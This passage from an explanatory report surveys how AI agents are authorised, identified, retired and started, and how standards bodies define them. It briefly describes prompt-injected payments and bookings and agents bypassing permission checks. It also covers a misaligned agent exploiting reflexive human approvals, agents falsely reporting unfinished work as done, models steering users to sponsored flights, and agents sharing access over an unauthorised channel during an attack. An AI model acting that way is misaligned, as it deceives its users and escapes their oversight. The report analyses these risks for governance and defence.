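5. When the agent proposes an action, AgentBound checks it against the delegated permissions, against the constitution, and against a "site action contract" that describes what the action would change at the airline and whether anyone could reverse it. Each check can permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest answer wins.
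6. The agent signs a receipt that records the action, the decision and the versions of the rules behind it, and AgentBound countersigns.

If Alice lowers her limit to $250 on day 40, the new limit applies on day 41, and she doesn't have to authorise the agent again. If she revokes the standing delegation, AgentBound issues no more task delegations. An ordinary 90-day key, by contrast, would keep working under whatever instructions the agent had stored.

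The scheme still needs somebody to be available. In an example receipt from Kaul and colleagues, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but its owner's rules require review, so the launch waits for human approval. Alice's agent might find a $240 fare at six in the morning, need her approval to book it, and lose the fare before she wakes up. If she loosens the rule, she must again trust the agent's judgement.

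So far AgentBound is a proposal without published evidence that it works. Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark that measures, among other things, how many forbidden actions get past the checks, but they report no results from it. They plan to release the benchmark and a reference implementation later. The design assumes that every action passes through AgentBound and that nobody has compromised its signing keys. An agent that could reach the airline's website another way would bypass the checks.

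Kaul and colleagues exclude prompt injection from what the framework defends against, so it might not stop a payment to the false bank account. Each morning the agent would receive fresh rules but also reload the old note. A rule that Alice must approve any new payee would stop the payment. Without such a rule, the payment could pass all three checks, and the receipt would prove that it had passed them.

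### Whether a changed agent keeps its permissions

Suppose the company that hosts Alice's agent replaces the agent's model but leaves its name, memory file and access to her card unchanged. Is it still the agent she authorised?

*SoulAuth* (KunYuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives people and long-lived agents an identity that stays the same when their keys, sessions or running programs change. This continuity of identity lets an investigator attribute actions before and after a change to one agent. It is different from continuity of mind or behaviour, and SoulAuth does not try to decide whether an agent with a different model or memory is still "the same mind".

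SoulAuth also separates identity from trust. If an operator moves an agent to another server, the agent keeps its identity and history, but a service has to reconsider whether to rely on the agent's earlier login. When the operator retires an agent, nobody may reuse its identifier, because old records would then point to two agents.

KunYuan and colleagues tested version 0.1.0 of the software and described the result as partial conformance. The software passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration assertions and 61 checks of whether it follows its own design, but nine further design checks remain unsatisfied. For example, some audit records still use an identifier meant for human users. The tests concern record-keeping, so they don't measure whether an agent behaves the same way after an upgrade.

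One argument for letting Alice's agent keep its permissions when its model is replaced is that she authorised a job with limits, not a particular set of model weights. A $600 limit applies whichever model the agent uses. KunYuan and colleagues cite a design by Zhao and Zhao that takes this view furthest. In that design, an agent's identity, memory and versioned software make it the same agent over time, and the model is a replaceable part. Another argument is practical, since companies replace models often. If every replacement cancelled every permission, Alice would face still more of the requests that South expects users to approve by reflex. An agent that lost its authority halfway through a booking could also leave her with a flight and no hotel.

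However, Alice's confidence in the agent came from watching the old model. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus. If a host using the same instruction replaced Claude with Grok, Alice's agent could start steering her towards expensive flights, although its name and memory had not changed. The old memory might make things worse. A note that reads "book the usual place, no need to ask" may lead one model to reserve the same $150 room as before and another to reserve whatever that hotel has left.

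Otsuka and colleagues describe a strict framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would detect a swapped model, at least where somebody trustworthy can compute the hash. But a small correction would invalidate the identity just as a complete replacement would, and the hash would not detect a corrupted memory file.

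When an agent's model is replaced, it makes more sense to keep the agent's identity and reconsider its permissions than to cancel the identity. Cancelling seems only to move the problem, since investigators would then have to connect the old agent's record to the new one's. Alice's agent could keep its name and history but be able only to search, not pay, until the new model had passed the tests that the old one passed. This depends on the host announcing the change and on somebody having written tests. The effort would probably be worthwhile for an agent that holds a company card, but it would be wasted on one that sends fare alerts.

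### What remains after an agent is gone

The same mismatch between an agent and its permissions appears in a list of risks from the Kantara Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on digital identity. Its discussion group had meant to extend a framework for human identities to cover AI agents, but found the problems different enough to need a framework of their own. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the risks include three that arise over an agent's lifetime:

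- An orphaned identity remains on the books after the operator has decommissioned the agent.
- A dormant credential still works although nobody is using it, so an attacker may be the first to notice.
- Identity drift occurs when an agent's capabilities change but its levels of trust and authorisation do not.

A model upgrade or a new tool can cause identity drift. If the travel firm approved a product for searching hotels and the supplier later enables it to issue refunds, the firm's records may still list it as a search tool. Orphaned identities and dormant credentials usually come from careless shutdowns. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which supplements the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires government bodies to securely shut down both individual agents and the computers they run on. The agency warns that late decommissioning can lead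 to "lingering access" and unintended agent activity.

Retiring an agent therefore takes more than stopping its program. If the travel firm stops the agent's process but forgets to revoke its key, it leaves behind a dormant credential. If it revokes the key but forgets to cancel the scheduled job, the agent starts every morning and fails to log in, though the firm can at least see those failures. If it also deletes the agent's memory, it may destroy evidence it needs when a customer complains a month later.

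These risks are plausible, but the list they come from does not show how often companies leave a working key behind. The Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), an initial draft, calls the exercise "compilation more than analysis". The group's chair proposed risks, and members with experience in digital identity commented on them each week. They did not score the risks or assess remedies. The list is still useful for checking that a shutdown plan has left nothing out.

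### Whether ephemeral agents are safer

Much of the advice on credentials suggests that agents should also be short-lived. An attacker cannot take over an agent after it has ended with its task, and the agent has no time to accumulate permissions that nobody remembers granting. If its memory is deleted too, a false note about a bank account is not passed on to the next agent. Short lifetimes therefore help against attacks that need time, such as copying a company's records a few at a time over several months.

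They help much less against an act that takes a second. A non-refundable booking or a leaked document outlasts the agent responsible for it. Ending an agent also does not undo what it passed to others. According to Biometric Update, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shared access information through an unauthorised channel.

Short lives also make agents harder to count. If Alice's host starts a new agent to check fares every 15 minutes, it starts 8,640 agents in 90 days, one for each token in the earlier comparison. TechInformed reports that the six agencies' guidance tells operators to keep a trusted registry and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. If an agent lasts four seconds, software has to add its entry before the first request and remove it soon afterwards. If removal lags, the registry fills with orphaned identities. The Kantara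 Initiative raises the same difficulty with permissions, which enterprises may struggle to create and revoke at the speed and scale required.

The host could instead register the fare checker once and log each run separately. KunYuan and colleagues accept that a computation may not need its own identity if it exists for a single request and runs under an application that is already accountable for it. The registry then stays short but no longer shows how many copies are running. Companies already struggle to manage the number of identities and agents they have. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 nonhuman identities for every human one in enterprise systems, and a survey in which organisations actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents on average.

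How much tracing an ephemeral agent needs depends on what has gone wrong. *How to Count AIs*, an article by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein that KunYuan and colleagues discuss, distinguishes a thin identity, which links an AI's action to a human principal, from a thick identity, which tells lasting AI entities apart. A hotel seeking payment needs only the thin kind, because it is looking for Alice, not the run that made the booking. But suppose forty runs, each with its own identifier, book the wrong room. Unless a record links them to a shared configuration or memory file, the mistakes look unrelated, and the operator may correct the bookings without finding the cause.

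Questioning an agent afterwards is harder still. Alice can ask a persistent agent why it chose the $590 suite, but she should treat the answer with caution, since agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues reported finishing work that they had not finished. An ephemeral agent leaves only what its operator saved. Running it again is a poor substitute for questioning it, because a model can respond differently to the same input and the hotel's web page may have changed.

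Signed receipts such as AgentBound's would outlast the agent, but they record only the action and the rules that governed it, not everything the model read beforehand. To discover that a hidden instruction in a hotel review caused the booking, an investigator would need the text of the review as the agent received it. The host can keep the text the agent reads on every run, including Alice's emails, but it would then hold a permanent archive of her correspondence that attackers might steal, even though the agent itself was short-lived.

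## Who starts the action

Anyone who investigates a wrong booking also has to find out why the agent began work at all. Initiative is the power to decide that an action should begin, and it comes in four degrees, according to what causes the action:

- A request: somebody asks for the work now. Alice tells her agent to find a room.
- A schedule: somebody chose the time beforehand. The agent checks fares every morning at six.
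- An outside event: somebody chose beforehand what should set the agent off. The airline cancels a flight, and its software starts moving passengers.
- The agent's own judgement: nobody specified the act or the occasion. The agent looks through Alice's email and calendar and concludes that she needs an earlier train.

### Three triggers and a heartbeat

Claude Code offers the first three in a single feature, which is still a research preview. A user saves a prompt, along with the code repositories and outside services the agent may use. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "Run now" button starts the work immediately, and a schedule can start it every weeknight, for example to label new bug reports. An event on GitHub, such as a proposed change to the code, can also start it, as can a monitoring program that detects too many errors. One saved task can have several of these triggers,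 so the degree of initiative is a property of each run rather than of the agent.

The trigger can also affect what the agent may do. In one permission mode, a Claude Code run started by the button or the schedule can usually publish a new page, visible only to the user, without asking first. A run started by a GitHub event or another program has to ask, probably because outsiders can cause such events. Anyone who has the task's access token can also send text along with the trigger, and Anthropic labels that text as untrusted data.

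For the fourth degree, the best-documented example is the "heartbeat" in OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw's documentation describes roughly this process:

1. A timer goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.
2. OpenClaw skips the turn if the agent is busy, if the time falls outside hours the user has set, or if the agent's checklist file is effectively empty.
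3. Otherwise it sends the model a standard prompt. This tells the model to read the checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and not revive old tasks from earlier chats.
4. The model works through the checklist. A sample one asks whether anything in the inboxes is urgent.
5. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw normally discards. If something does, the model writes an alert, and it can use its tools because each heartbeat is a full turn for the agent.

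A clock starts every heartbeat, but a heartbeat differs from an ordinary schedule in how much its checklist can leave the agent to decide. An instruction such as "check me in for my flight" settles whether to act, whereas "deal with anything urgent" leaves that decision almost entirely to the agent. If the user has no checklist, OpenClaw still wakes the agent on time, and the model chooses what, if anything, needs doing. The documentation calls the default prompt "intentionally broad", which is hard to reconcile with the strict wording it prints. A user can also tell the agent to rewrite an outdated checklist, so the agent helps set its own agenda for later heartbeats.

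### Initiative and autonomy

How much freedom an agent has in carrying out a task is separate from who starts it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision because developers could set the same model with the same tools to any of five levels. It names each level after the user's role and illustrates all five with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The last column below uses a trip as the example instead.

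| Level | User's role | What the user does | If Alice wants a trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | She searches for hotels, and the agent summarises reviews when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | She picks flights while the agent compares hotels, and she edits its shortlist |
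| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the trip and asks which district she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off important actions | The agent chooses everything and asks her to approve the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent books the trip, and she can follow it in the log |

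"Operator" here means a user who directs most of what the agent does, not the company or person who runs the agent. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator product at level 2.

All five versions begin with the same request, so the levels measure what happens after someone starts the agent. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as the person or AI that issues the initial request. In their example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The medical agent may ask the chatbot to clarify the question, but the medical agent doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange. Likewise, if Alice asks for a room and her agent asks whether she wants breakfast, she is still the one who began the task.

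An agent can therefore have a lot of freedom and no initiative. The level 5 agent in the paper does nothing until it receives one sentence, then finds data, writes code, changes its plan when it meets obstacles and polishes a full report without consulting anyone. At level 1, an agent may notice what its user is working on and suggest a search nobody asked for, but it cannot run the search until the user approves. A level 1 travel agent might warn Alice that her passport expires before her trip, but it could not apply for a new one without her approval.

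Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An evaluator would give the agent a task to do alone, then add help from a user until it performed well enough. This would measure how much supervision the agent needs, but not how often it starts something unasked, because every test begins with an assigned task.

### Initiative and persistence

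Long-lived agents do not necessarily have much initiative. A program that monitors an airline's servers can run for ten years and act only when an alarm goes off, responding in a way that an engineer chose at the start.

A short-lived agent can also start the action. OpenClaw has a setting that runs each heartbeat in a fresh session with no record of earlier conversations, and each of these short runs can still decide that something needs doing. Only the purpose it judges the situation against has to last from one run to the next, and a few lines in a text file are enough to store that.

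### Two theories of unrequested action

Two papers from 2026 propose how an agent could decide for itself when to act. Neither tests a complete agent of the kind it describes.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses the term "activation problem" for the problem of deciding whether, when and how to act. A personal agent might notice three things at once: a critical warning from a system at work, messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The work warning probably comes first. But if the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and a colleague could deal with the warning. A fixed ranking of alerts could not adjust for this, because the right order depends on what the user cares about and what else is happening.

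Ferreira separates three kinds of behaviour:

- Commanded behaviour follows an instruction that comes from somebody with authority, tells the agent to act, and applies now. A rule that Alice set last month can authorise an act today, but it does not command one.
- Triggered behaviour follows from a fixed rule that already settles whether, when and how to respond, as a thermostat's does.
- Proactive behaviour has no current instruction behind it. It occurs when the agent's assessment of the situation passes a threshold.

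If Alice says "send the report" and her agent also points out a clash in her calendar, sending the report is commanded and mentioning the clash is proactive. Behaviour that follows a timer is not triggered if the timer only prompts the agent to assess the situation, so an OpenClaw agent that finds an urgent email during a heartbeat and acts on it is proactive.

The threshold moves with the circumstances. A standing commitment i, such as protecting Alice's travel plans, can lead to action at time t only if

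λᵢ,ₜ > ϑₜ

where λ is how ready that commitment is to become behaviour and ϑ is the threshold. The threshold generally rises when an action would be risky, intrusive or uncertain, and falls when the matter is urgent or inaction could cause harm. Passing it means only that the agent should make a decision. The agent then chooses among the actions its rules permit, which always include waiting and doing nothing. Among actions that would do the job adequately, Ferreira requires it to prefer the one with the smaller footprint, meaning fewer changes, fewer resources and less that nobody can reverse.

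This means the agent's records can show when it decided not to act. An investigator could distinguish an agent that considered waking Alice and decided against it from one that never saw a reason to consider it. However, Ferreira reports no empirical results and leaves developers to work out how to calculate λ and ϑ, which is most of the difficulty. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could exploit a threshold that falls with urgency, because a message that only looks urgent makes the agent more likely to act.

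The software around a model currently usually determines when an agent begins, retries and stops. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes moving some of that control into an adaptive component, the artificial id, which would decide whether the agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to carry out that decision. The names come from psychoanalysis, but the paper claims only that the components are similar in function to their namesakes.

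Such an agent could choose its next action to serve a purpose its user delegated earlier, without a new request. Shkolnikov concludes that possession of a user's credential is then poor evidence that the user authorised a particular action. Investigators would need a record that connects the delegation to the agent, the action it selected, the tool it used and the result. The limits on the agent's authority would also have to be kept outside the adaptive component, so that the agent could not learn to bypass them.

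The paper includes an experiment with simulated bacteria, not an AI agent. A small controller steered a body around a virtual dish. It received no reward for approaching food, but its lifetime ran down twenty times more slowly when the body was near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a surviving one took over the same body. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel and repeated each condition three times.

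In the first version, the controllers that lasted kept the body near the food by pushing constantly backwards, without using the sensors. In the second version, this no longer worked well, and controllers with only twenty parameters came to use the food sensor. They spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food in the three repeats, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push. The third version swapped the sensor's left and right. Populations that could no longer adapt fell below 1%, while those that could adapt recovered to above 40.5% in all three repeats.

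These results show that useful behaviour, including behaviour the designer did not intend, can develop in a very simple controller without an assigned goal. They are weak evidence about an agent with a user's credentials. Shkolnikov lists nine risks of persistent agents and marks two as demonstrated, one as implied and six as untested. The untested risks include an agent exceeding its authority and investigators losing track of who was behind an action.

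### What consent means when the principal is absent

Suppose Alice's agent has a heartbeat every 30 minutes, day and night, and needs her approval after 5% of them. The 5% is an assumption chosen for illustration. Over 30 days:

48 × 30 = 1,440 heartbeats

1,440 × 0.05 = 72 requests

That is 2.4 requests a day, which Alice could probably manage. If she sleeps for eight hours a night and the requests arrive evenly, 24 of the 72 come while she is asleep. She could run the heartbeat only between 9:00 and 22:00, which would cut the total to 39, but the agent would then notice nothing overnight. With five such agents running day and night, she would receive 12 requests a day.

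South expects users in general to start approving requests by reflex, and Alice may do the same. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent might exploit this habit to get risky actions approved. They also point out that when an agent needs only one simple approval to cause a harmful result, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

The 72 requests cover every action that needs approval only if the agent always knows when to ask, which Feng and colleagues consider hard to do reliably. If it recognises only nine in ten such actions, the 72 requests come from 80 actions, and the other eight go ahead without Alice's knowledge.

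The standing delegation described earlier lets an agent work while Alice sleeps, but it doesn't settle whether she has consented to each thing the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's saved tasks, the agent carries out the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. Normally a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. If it blocks too many, or if the user has set a rule that requires the agent to ask, the run stops until somebody answers. Whatever the agent does through the user's connected accounts appears under the user's name.

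The second model's permission is a safety check, not the user's consent to that action. At most, the user has agreed to let a model make such decisions. Advance consent means more when it covers a situation the principal could picture. If Alice writes "rebook me if the airline cancels, up to $300", she has consented to a $250 seat on the next flight. It is much less clear that she has consented to one from an airport three hours away. If the agent asks her and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether she agrees or is asleep.

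### Harm from not acting

Giving an agent no initiative can harm its user. Suppose an airline cancels Alice's morning flight at 2 a.m. and emails her. An agent that works only on request does nothing until she asks about the trip at 7, and by then other passengers have taken the remaining seats. The agent had access to the email and could have rebooked her, so her loss comes from the rule that it must wait. Ferreira allows for this by making potential harm from inaction one of the factors that lower the threshold.

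An agent with initiative can fail in the same way, and its user may be less prepared for it. Alice may check her flight before bed if she knows that her agent waits for requests, but she probably won't if she believes it is watching the flight. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat without delivering any message to an outside channel, so an agent could notice the cancellation and Alice would hear nothing. OpenClaw also discards up to 300 characters of text that accompany the "nothing needs attention" acknowledgement, so a short warning would be lost if the model mistakenly added the acknowledgement to it. Scheduled tasks in Claude Code can also fail without the user noticing. Anthropic explains that a run is marked as succeeded if its session ended without a reported failure, whether or not the agent completed the work.

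Since initiative and autonomy are separate, Alice could let her agent wake her about a cancelled flight without letting it buy a new ticket. That would prevent much of the harm from inaction and put little money at risk. The alert would still fail if she slept through it, and if the agent woke her for every gate change, she would soon turn the alerts off.

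## Why there is no standard classification

Alice could now record that her agent acts for her, that a company hosts it, that it holds a standing delegation and that a timer starts it every half hour, but she would have to design the form herself. Governments and standards bodies have defined agents and set requirements for them, but none of the official documents discussed below classifies agents by whom they act for, how they receive authority, what their identity is bound to, how long they last and who starts their actions.

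### The argument that the word does harm

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that the vagueness of the word causes real problems. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People apply the word "agent" to systems that differ in important ways.
2. Readers infer from the word that a system has certain properties.
3. Some of these inferences are wrong, and they mislead researchers, the public and eventually lawmakers.
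4. Researchers should therefore redefine the word.

Bent has good evidence that the word "agent" covers very different systems. She compares two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agents" in their titles. One connects several language models to make medical decisions. The other uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, to train programs to play hide and seek. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a model decide the control flow of an application. A program that asks a model once whether to send an email to sales or to support might be an agent by LangChain's definition but not by Anthropic's.

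The problem is also old. The earliest use of the term in AI that Bent found is in a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, which described an "active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Few people would now give a script-follower as their example of an agent. About twenty years later, in a remark that Willison quotes at second hand, Hewitt said that agent researchers were embarrassed by the question of what an agent is, just as the rest of AI was embarrassed by the question of what intelligence is. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

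Bent has less evidence about what readers infer from the word "agent". She cites no survey or experiment, and her best examples concern researchers. Several groups have published benchmarks for agents without fully defining an agent, so each benchmark tests whatever its makers assumed agents do. As a result, two systems can score well "as agents" on tests that have little in common.

The harm to policy is mostly a prediction. Bent's example is two terms from a non-profit advocacy group. "Agenticity" is how well a system achieves complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" is how far it has authority to represent its user. She objects that writers on public policy have already cited these definitions, although researchers have not agreed on any. But she doesn't identify a law or regulation that went wrong because of them. "Agentiality" is also worth keeping, because it is the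 only term she discusses that directly addresses whom an agent represents. *Mind the Gap*, the survey of regulatory instruments, supports her argument more firmly. It finds that legal definitions conflate what a model can do with how an agent is built.

A buyer could easily make the same kind of mistake, though Bent does not discuss purchasing. A traveller who understands "agent" as a lawyer does would expect loyalty, but most of the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

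Even if the word "agent" does mislead people, they could keep it and add whatever details matter. Bent similarly asks researchers to state which aspects of an agent they are studying, and benchmark makers to state which ones they measure. She answers the objection that nobody can impose a vocabulary on such a decentralised field by saying that people will adopt hers if they find it useful. That is reasonable, though the same could have been said of the ten definitions that Franklin and Graesser compared in 1996.

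### What Bent would count as an agent

Bent proposes three minimum conditions for being an agent. An agent must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe. It must pursue goals through several planned steps, which it adapts to circumstances. It must also keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. A simple chatbot does not qualify because it only answers messages.

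Systems that pass can then differ along five dimensions, each with three levels. She illustrates them with examples like these:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | A factory arm picks up known parts | A delivery robot steers around obstacles | A household robot chooses and combines utensils for each recipe |
| Goals | A stock system rearranges a warehouse for urgent orders | A project assistant weighs deadlines against workload | A teaching system sets and revises aims for each student |
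| Coherence over time | A smart home remembers recent settings | A personal assistant tracks tasks across conversations | A research system draws on experiments from months ago |
| Learning | A document classifier improves through periodic retraining | An inspection system adapts to new product variations | A traffic system carries strategies from one district to another |
| Autonomy | A trading program stops when a preset rule tells it to | A drone diagnoses a fault and changes its plan | A factory controller devises a response to faults it has never met |

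This scheme can describe 3⁵ = 243 profiles, which is far more informative than a yes or no. Even an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, with intermediate autonomy and coherence over time but hardly any ability to learn. Bent rates a personal assistant that makes travel plans as intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold.

The levels are matters of judgement for now, and Bent acknowledges that the field still needs ways to measure them. A larger limitation for this report is that all five dimensions describe what a system can do. If Alice and the airline used the same program with the same memory and tools, both deployments would have much the same profile, although one serves a traveller and the other a company.

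The condition about persistent state is also hard to apply to short-lived agents. A program that books one room, deletes its notes and ends has kept track of its environment from one step to the next. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether an "interaction" means a single step or a whole conversation.

### Whether a shared technical definition is enough

Willison's definition, under which an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", avoids this difficulty. It requires no memory beyond the record of earlier steps in the loop, and Willison suggests that developers can add long-term memory through more tools.

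Willison's claim that builders now share this definition rests on his own conversations and on the design of popular programming interfaces, not on a survey. Kasselman and colleagues' proposal for agent identity gives the claim some independent support, because it also defines an agent by a loop of language model and tools. Agreement is weaker outside this group of builders. Willison reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likes to describe agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", which emphasises independence and whom the agent works for instead of a loop.

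Bent and Willison can both be right, because builders can agree on how agents work while their customers remain confused about whom they serve. All four travel deployments run tools in a loop to achieve a goal, so this definition doesn't distinguish them by whom they serve. It also doesn't specify how long an agent lasts. Willison means a "bounded loop", which has a stopping condition, but that condition limits only a single run. An OpenClaw agent with a heartbeat can run thousands of bounded loops over several months, and its owner can't use the definition to decide when to withdraw its permissions.

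Willison also believes that agents, unlike people, cannot be held accountable, and he quotes a 1979 IBM training slide with the same claim about computers. If he is right, some person or organisation has to answer for each agent, but his definition does not help identify which one.

### What governments and standards bodies have produced

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but as adopted it has no separate category for agents. It regulates "AI systems", a term broad enough to include agents built on language models, and sorts them largely by use. An agent that screens job applicants therefore faces stricter rules than one that books hotel rooms. The act also distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the travel firm's case, the supplier would be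 the provider and the firm the deployer. Alice would be neither when she books a holiday, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This closely follows the computer-science tradition and, like it, does not specify who set those goals. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a more practical approach in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework mainly sorts the duties of organisations rather than the agents.

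In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. In its notice of the paper, NIST (2026) describes them as software that uses "data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". The payroll program that Franklin and Graesser refused to call an agent could arguably meet the notice's description, but not the paper's.

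By October, NIST had moved from asking questions to setting requirements. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. These requirements apply to agents in general. Organisations adjust them to the risk posed by an agent's transactions and by the data and tools it can use, but they don't have to classify the agent by type.

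The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on parts of the problem in its OAuth and WIMSE groups. At its November meeting in San Francisco, engineers also discussed how to trace delegation and interactions between agents. Flanagan describes this as a "Birds of a Feather" session named Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF uses "Birds of a Feather" for exploratory meetings on topics that may or may not get a working group.

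*Taxonomy for Agentic AI Use Cases* (Schott, Maisonneuve and colleagues, 2026), an IETF document, divides uses of agents into seven areas, such as transport, discovery and identity, with 31 categories beneath them. The areas overlap on purpose, because the aim is to find out which internet protocols each use needs. Alice's trip and the airline's rebooking would both fall under authorization and agent-to-tool interaction, so the taxonomy would not separate them by principal. It requires anyone who describes a use to identify trust boundaries, such as the one between a user's device and an outside company that provides an agent. An engineer could learn from these boundaries that a vendor is involved, but not whose interests the agent serves.

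| Document or group | What it sorts or specifies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems by use, and organisations by role | Binding law, adopted in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms | Published in 2022, voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | Duties of organisations | Published in January 2026, voluntary |
| NIST's concept paper | Questions and possible business uses | Draft of February 2026 |
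| NIST's ten tenets | Requirements for identity systems | Blog post of 27 October 2026 |
| WIMSE's draft on agents | Running programs | Working-group draft, not yet a standard |
| AUDIT | Nothing yet | Exploratory session |
| Schott and colleagues' taxonomy | Uses, by the protocols they need | Individual draft of 4 July 2026, which expires on 5 January 2027 |

NIST plans to follow its tenets with a practice guide that includes example systems. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Biometric Update says a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI". The page therefore uses "SI agents" in its request for comments but links to a concept paper about AI agents.

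### Four possible explanations

Official bodies may lack a common classification because they classify agents for different purposes. Two American documents from October 2026 are a good test of this, because NIST was involved in both. One sets out its identity tenets. The other, published with the National Security Agency and CISA, gives guidance on incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, complains that this guidance treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. Such an action therefore falls outside the guidance's definition of a control incident.

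A hidden instruction made Alice's agent book the $590 suite. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model acts without instructions has reason to exclude this case, because somebody did instruct the agent. Alice needs a system that includes it, because whoever gave the instruction had no right to spend her money. Biometric Update names prompt injection among the threats that NIST's identity tenets address. NIST thus set different boundaries in the same month because its purposes differed.

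Some purposes also need only a very simple classification. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, divides agents by whether they do a job for the business or a task for one person. Both kinds get their own identity, but an agent working for one person also carries that person's identity with each request. If A is the set of actions open to the agent and U the set open to the person, the agent may perform only

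A ∩ U

An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, while one that changes servers at an engineer's request usually works for the engineer. Knowing whom an agent works for is enough to decide which credentials to issue, but it would be of little use to a regulator who wanted to know which agents might mislead customers.

A second possible explanation is that the bodies classify different things. When the supplier's product books a room for the travel firm, the AI Act applies to a system and two companies. WIMSE covers a running process, OAuth a grant of permission, and the IETF taxonomy a use. These descriptions can all be correct at once, so combining them in one list would wrongly present them as alternatives.

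Commercial interest is a third possible reason. The categories that 1Password and Ping Identity use fit the products they sell, and a customer who has sorted thousands of agents into one company's categories has a reason not to switch. This helps explain why company schemes differ, but not why public bodies, which have no such products, have not settled on a scheme either. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, since a developer whose agent must work with four proprietary identity systems has to build four connections. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by Fisher and Galluzzo, reports that businesses and identity companies agree that agents need their own identities.

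Finally, products may change faster than standards, and NIST's project gives this some support. Its February concept paper focused on agents inside businesses and left out external agents from untrusted sources. By October, the tenets also covered consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre begins such work.

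Differences in purpose and in what is being classified explain the disagreement better than the speed of commercial development does, and they would remain even if companies stopped releasing new agents. Researchers disagreed just as much in the 1990s, before companies began rushing to connect language models to people's accounts. That rush may explain why official work on agents is unfinished.

### What developers disclose

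Any classification also needs information about the agents it covers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) uses public sources and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents. It sorts them into chat applications with agentic tools, browser agents and agents for business workflows, and records 45 pieces of information about each, including its origins, design, capabilities and safety features.

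The three groups describe the kind of product, so they do not show whom an agent acts for. A browser agent can belong to a traveller or to a travel firm. The index also found that most of the agents depend on a few families of models, so the underlying model is a poor way to tell products apart.

Developers tended to share more about what their agents could do than about safety. They disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Most of the agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

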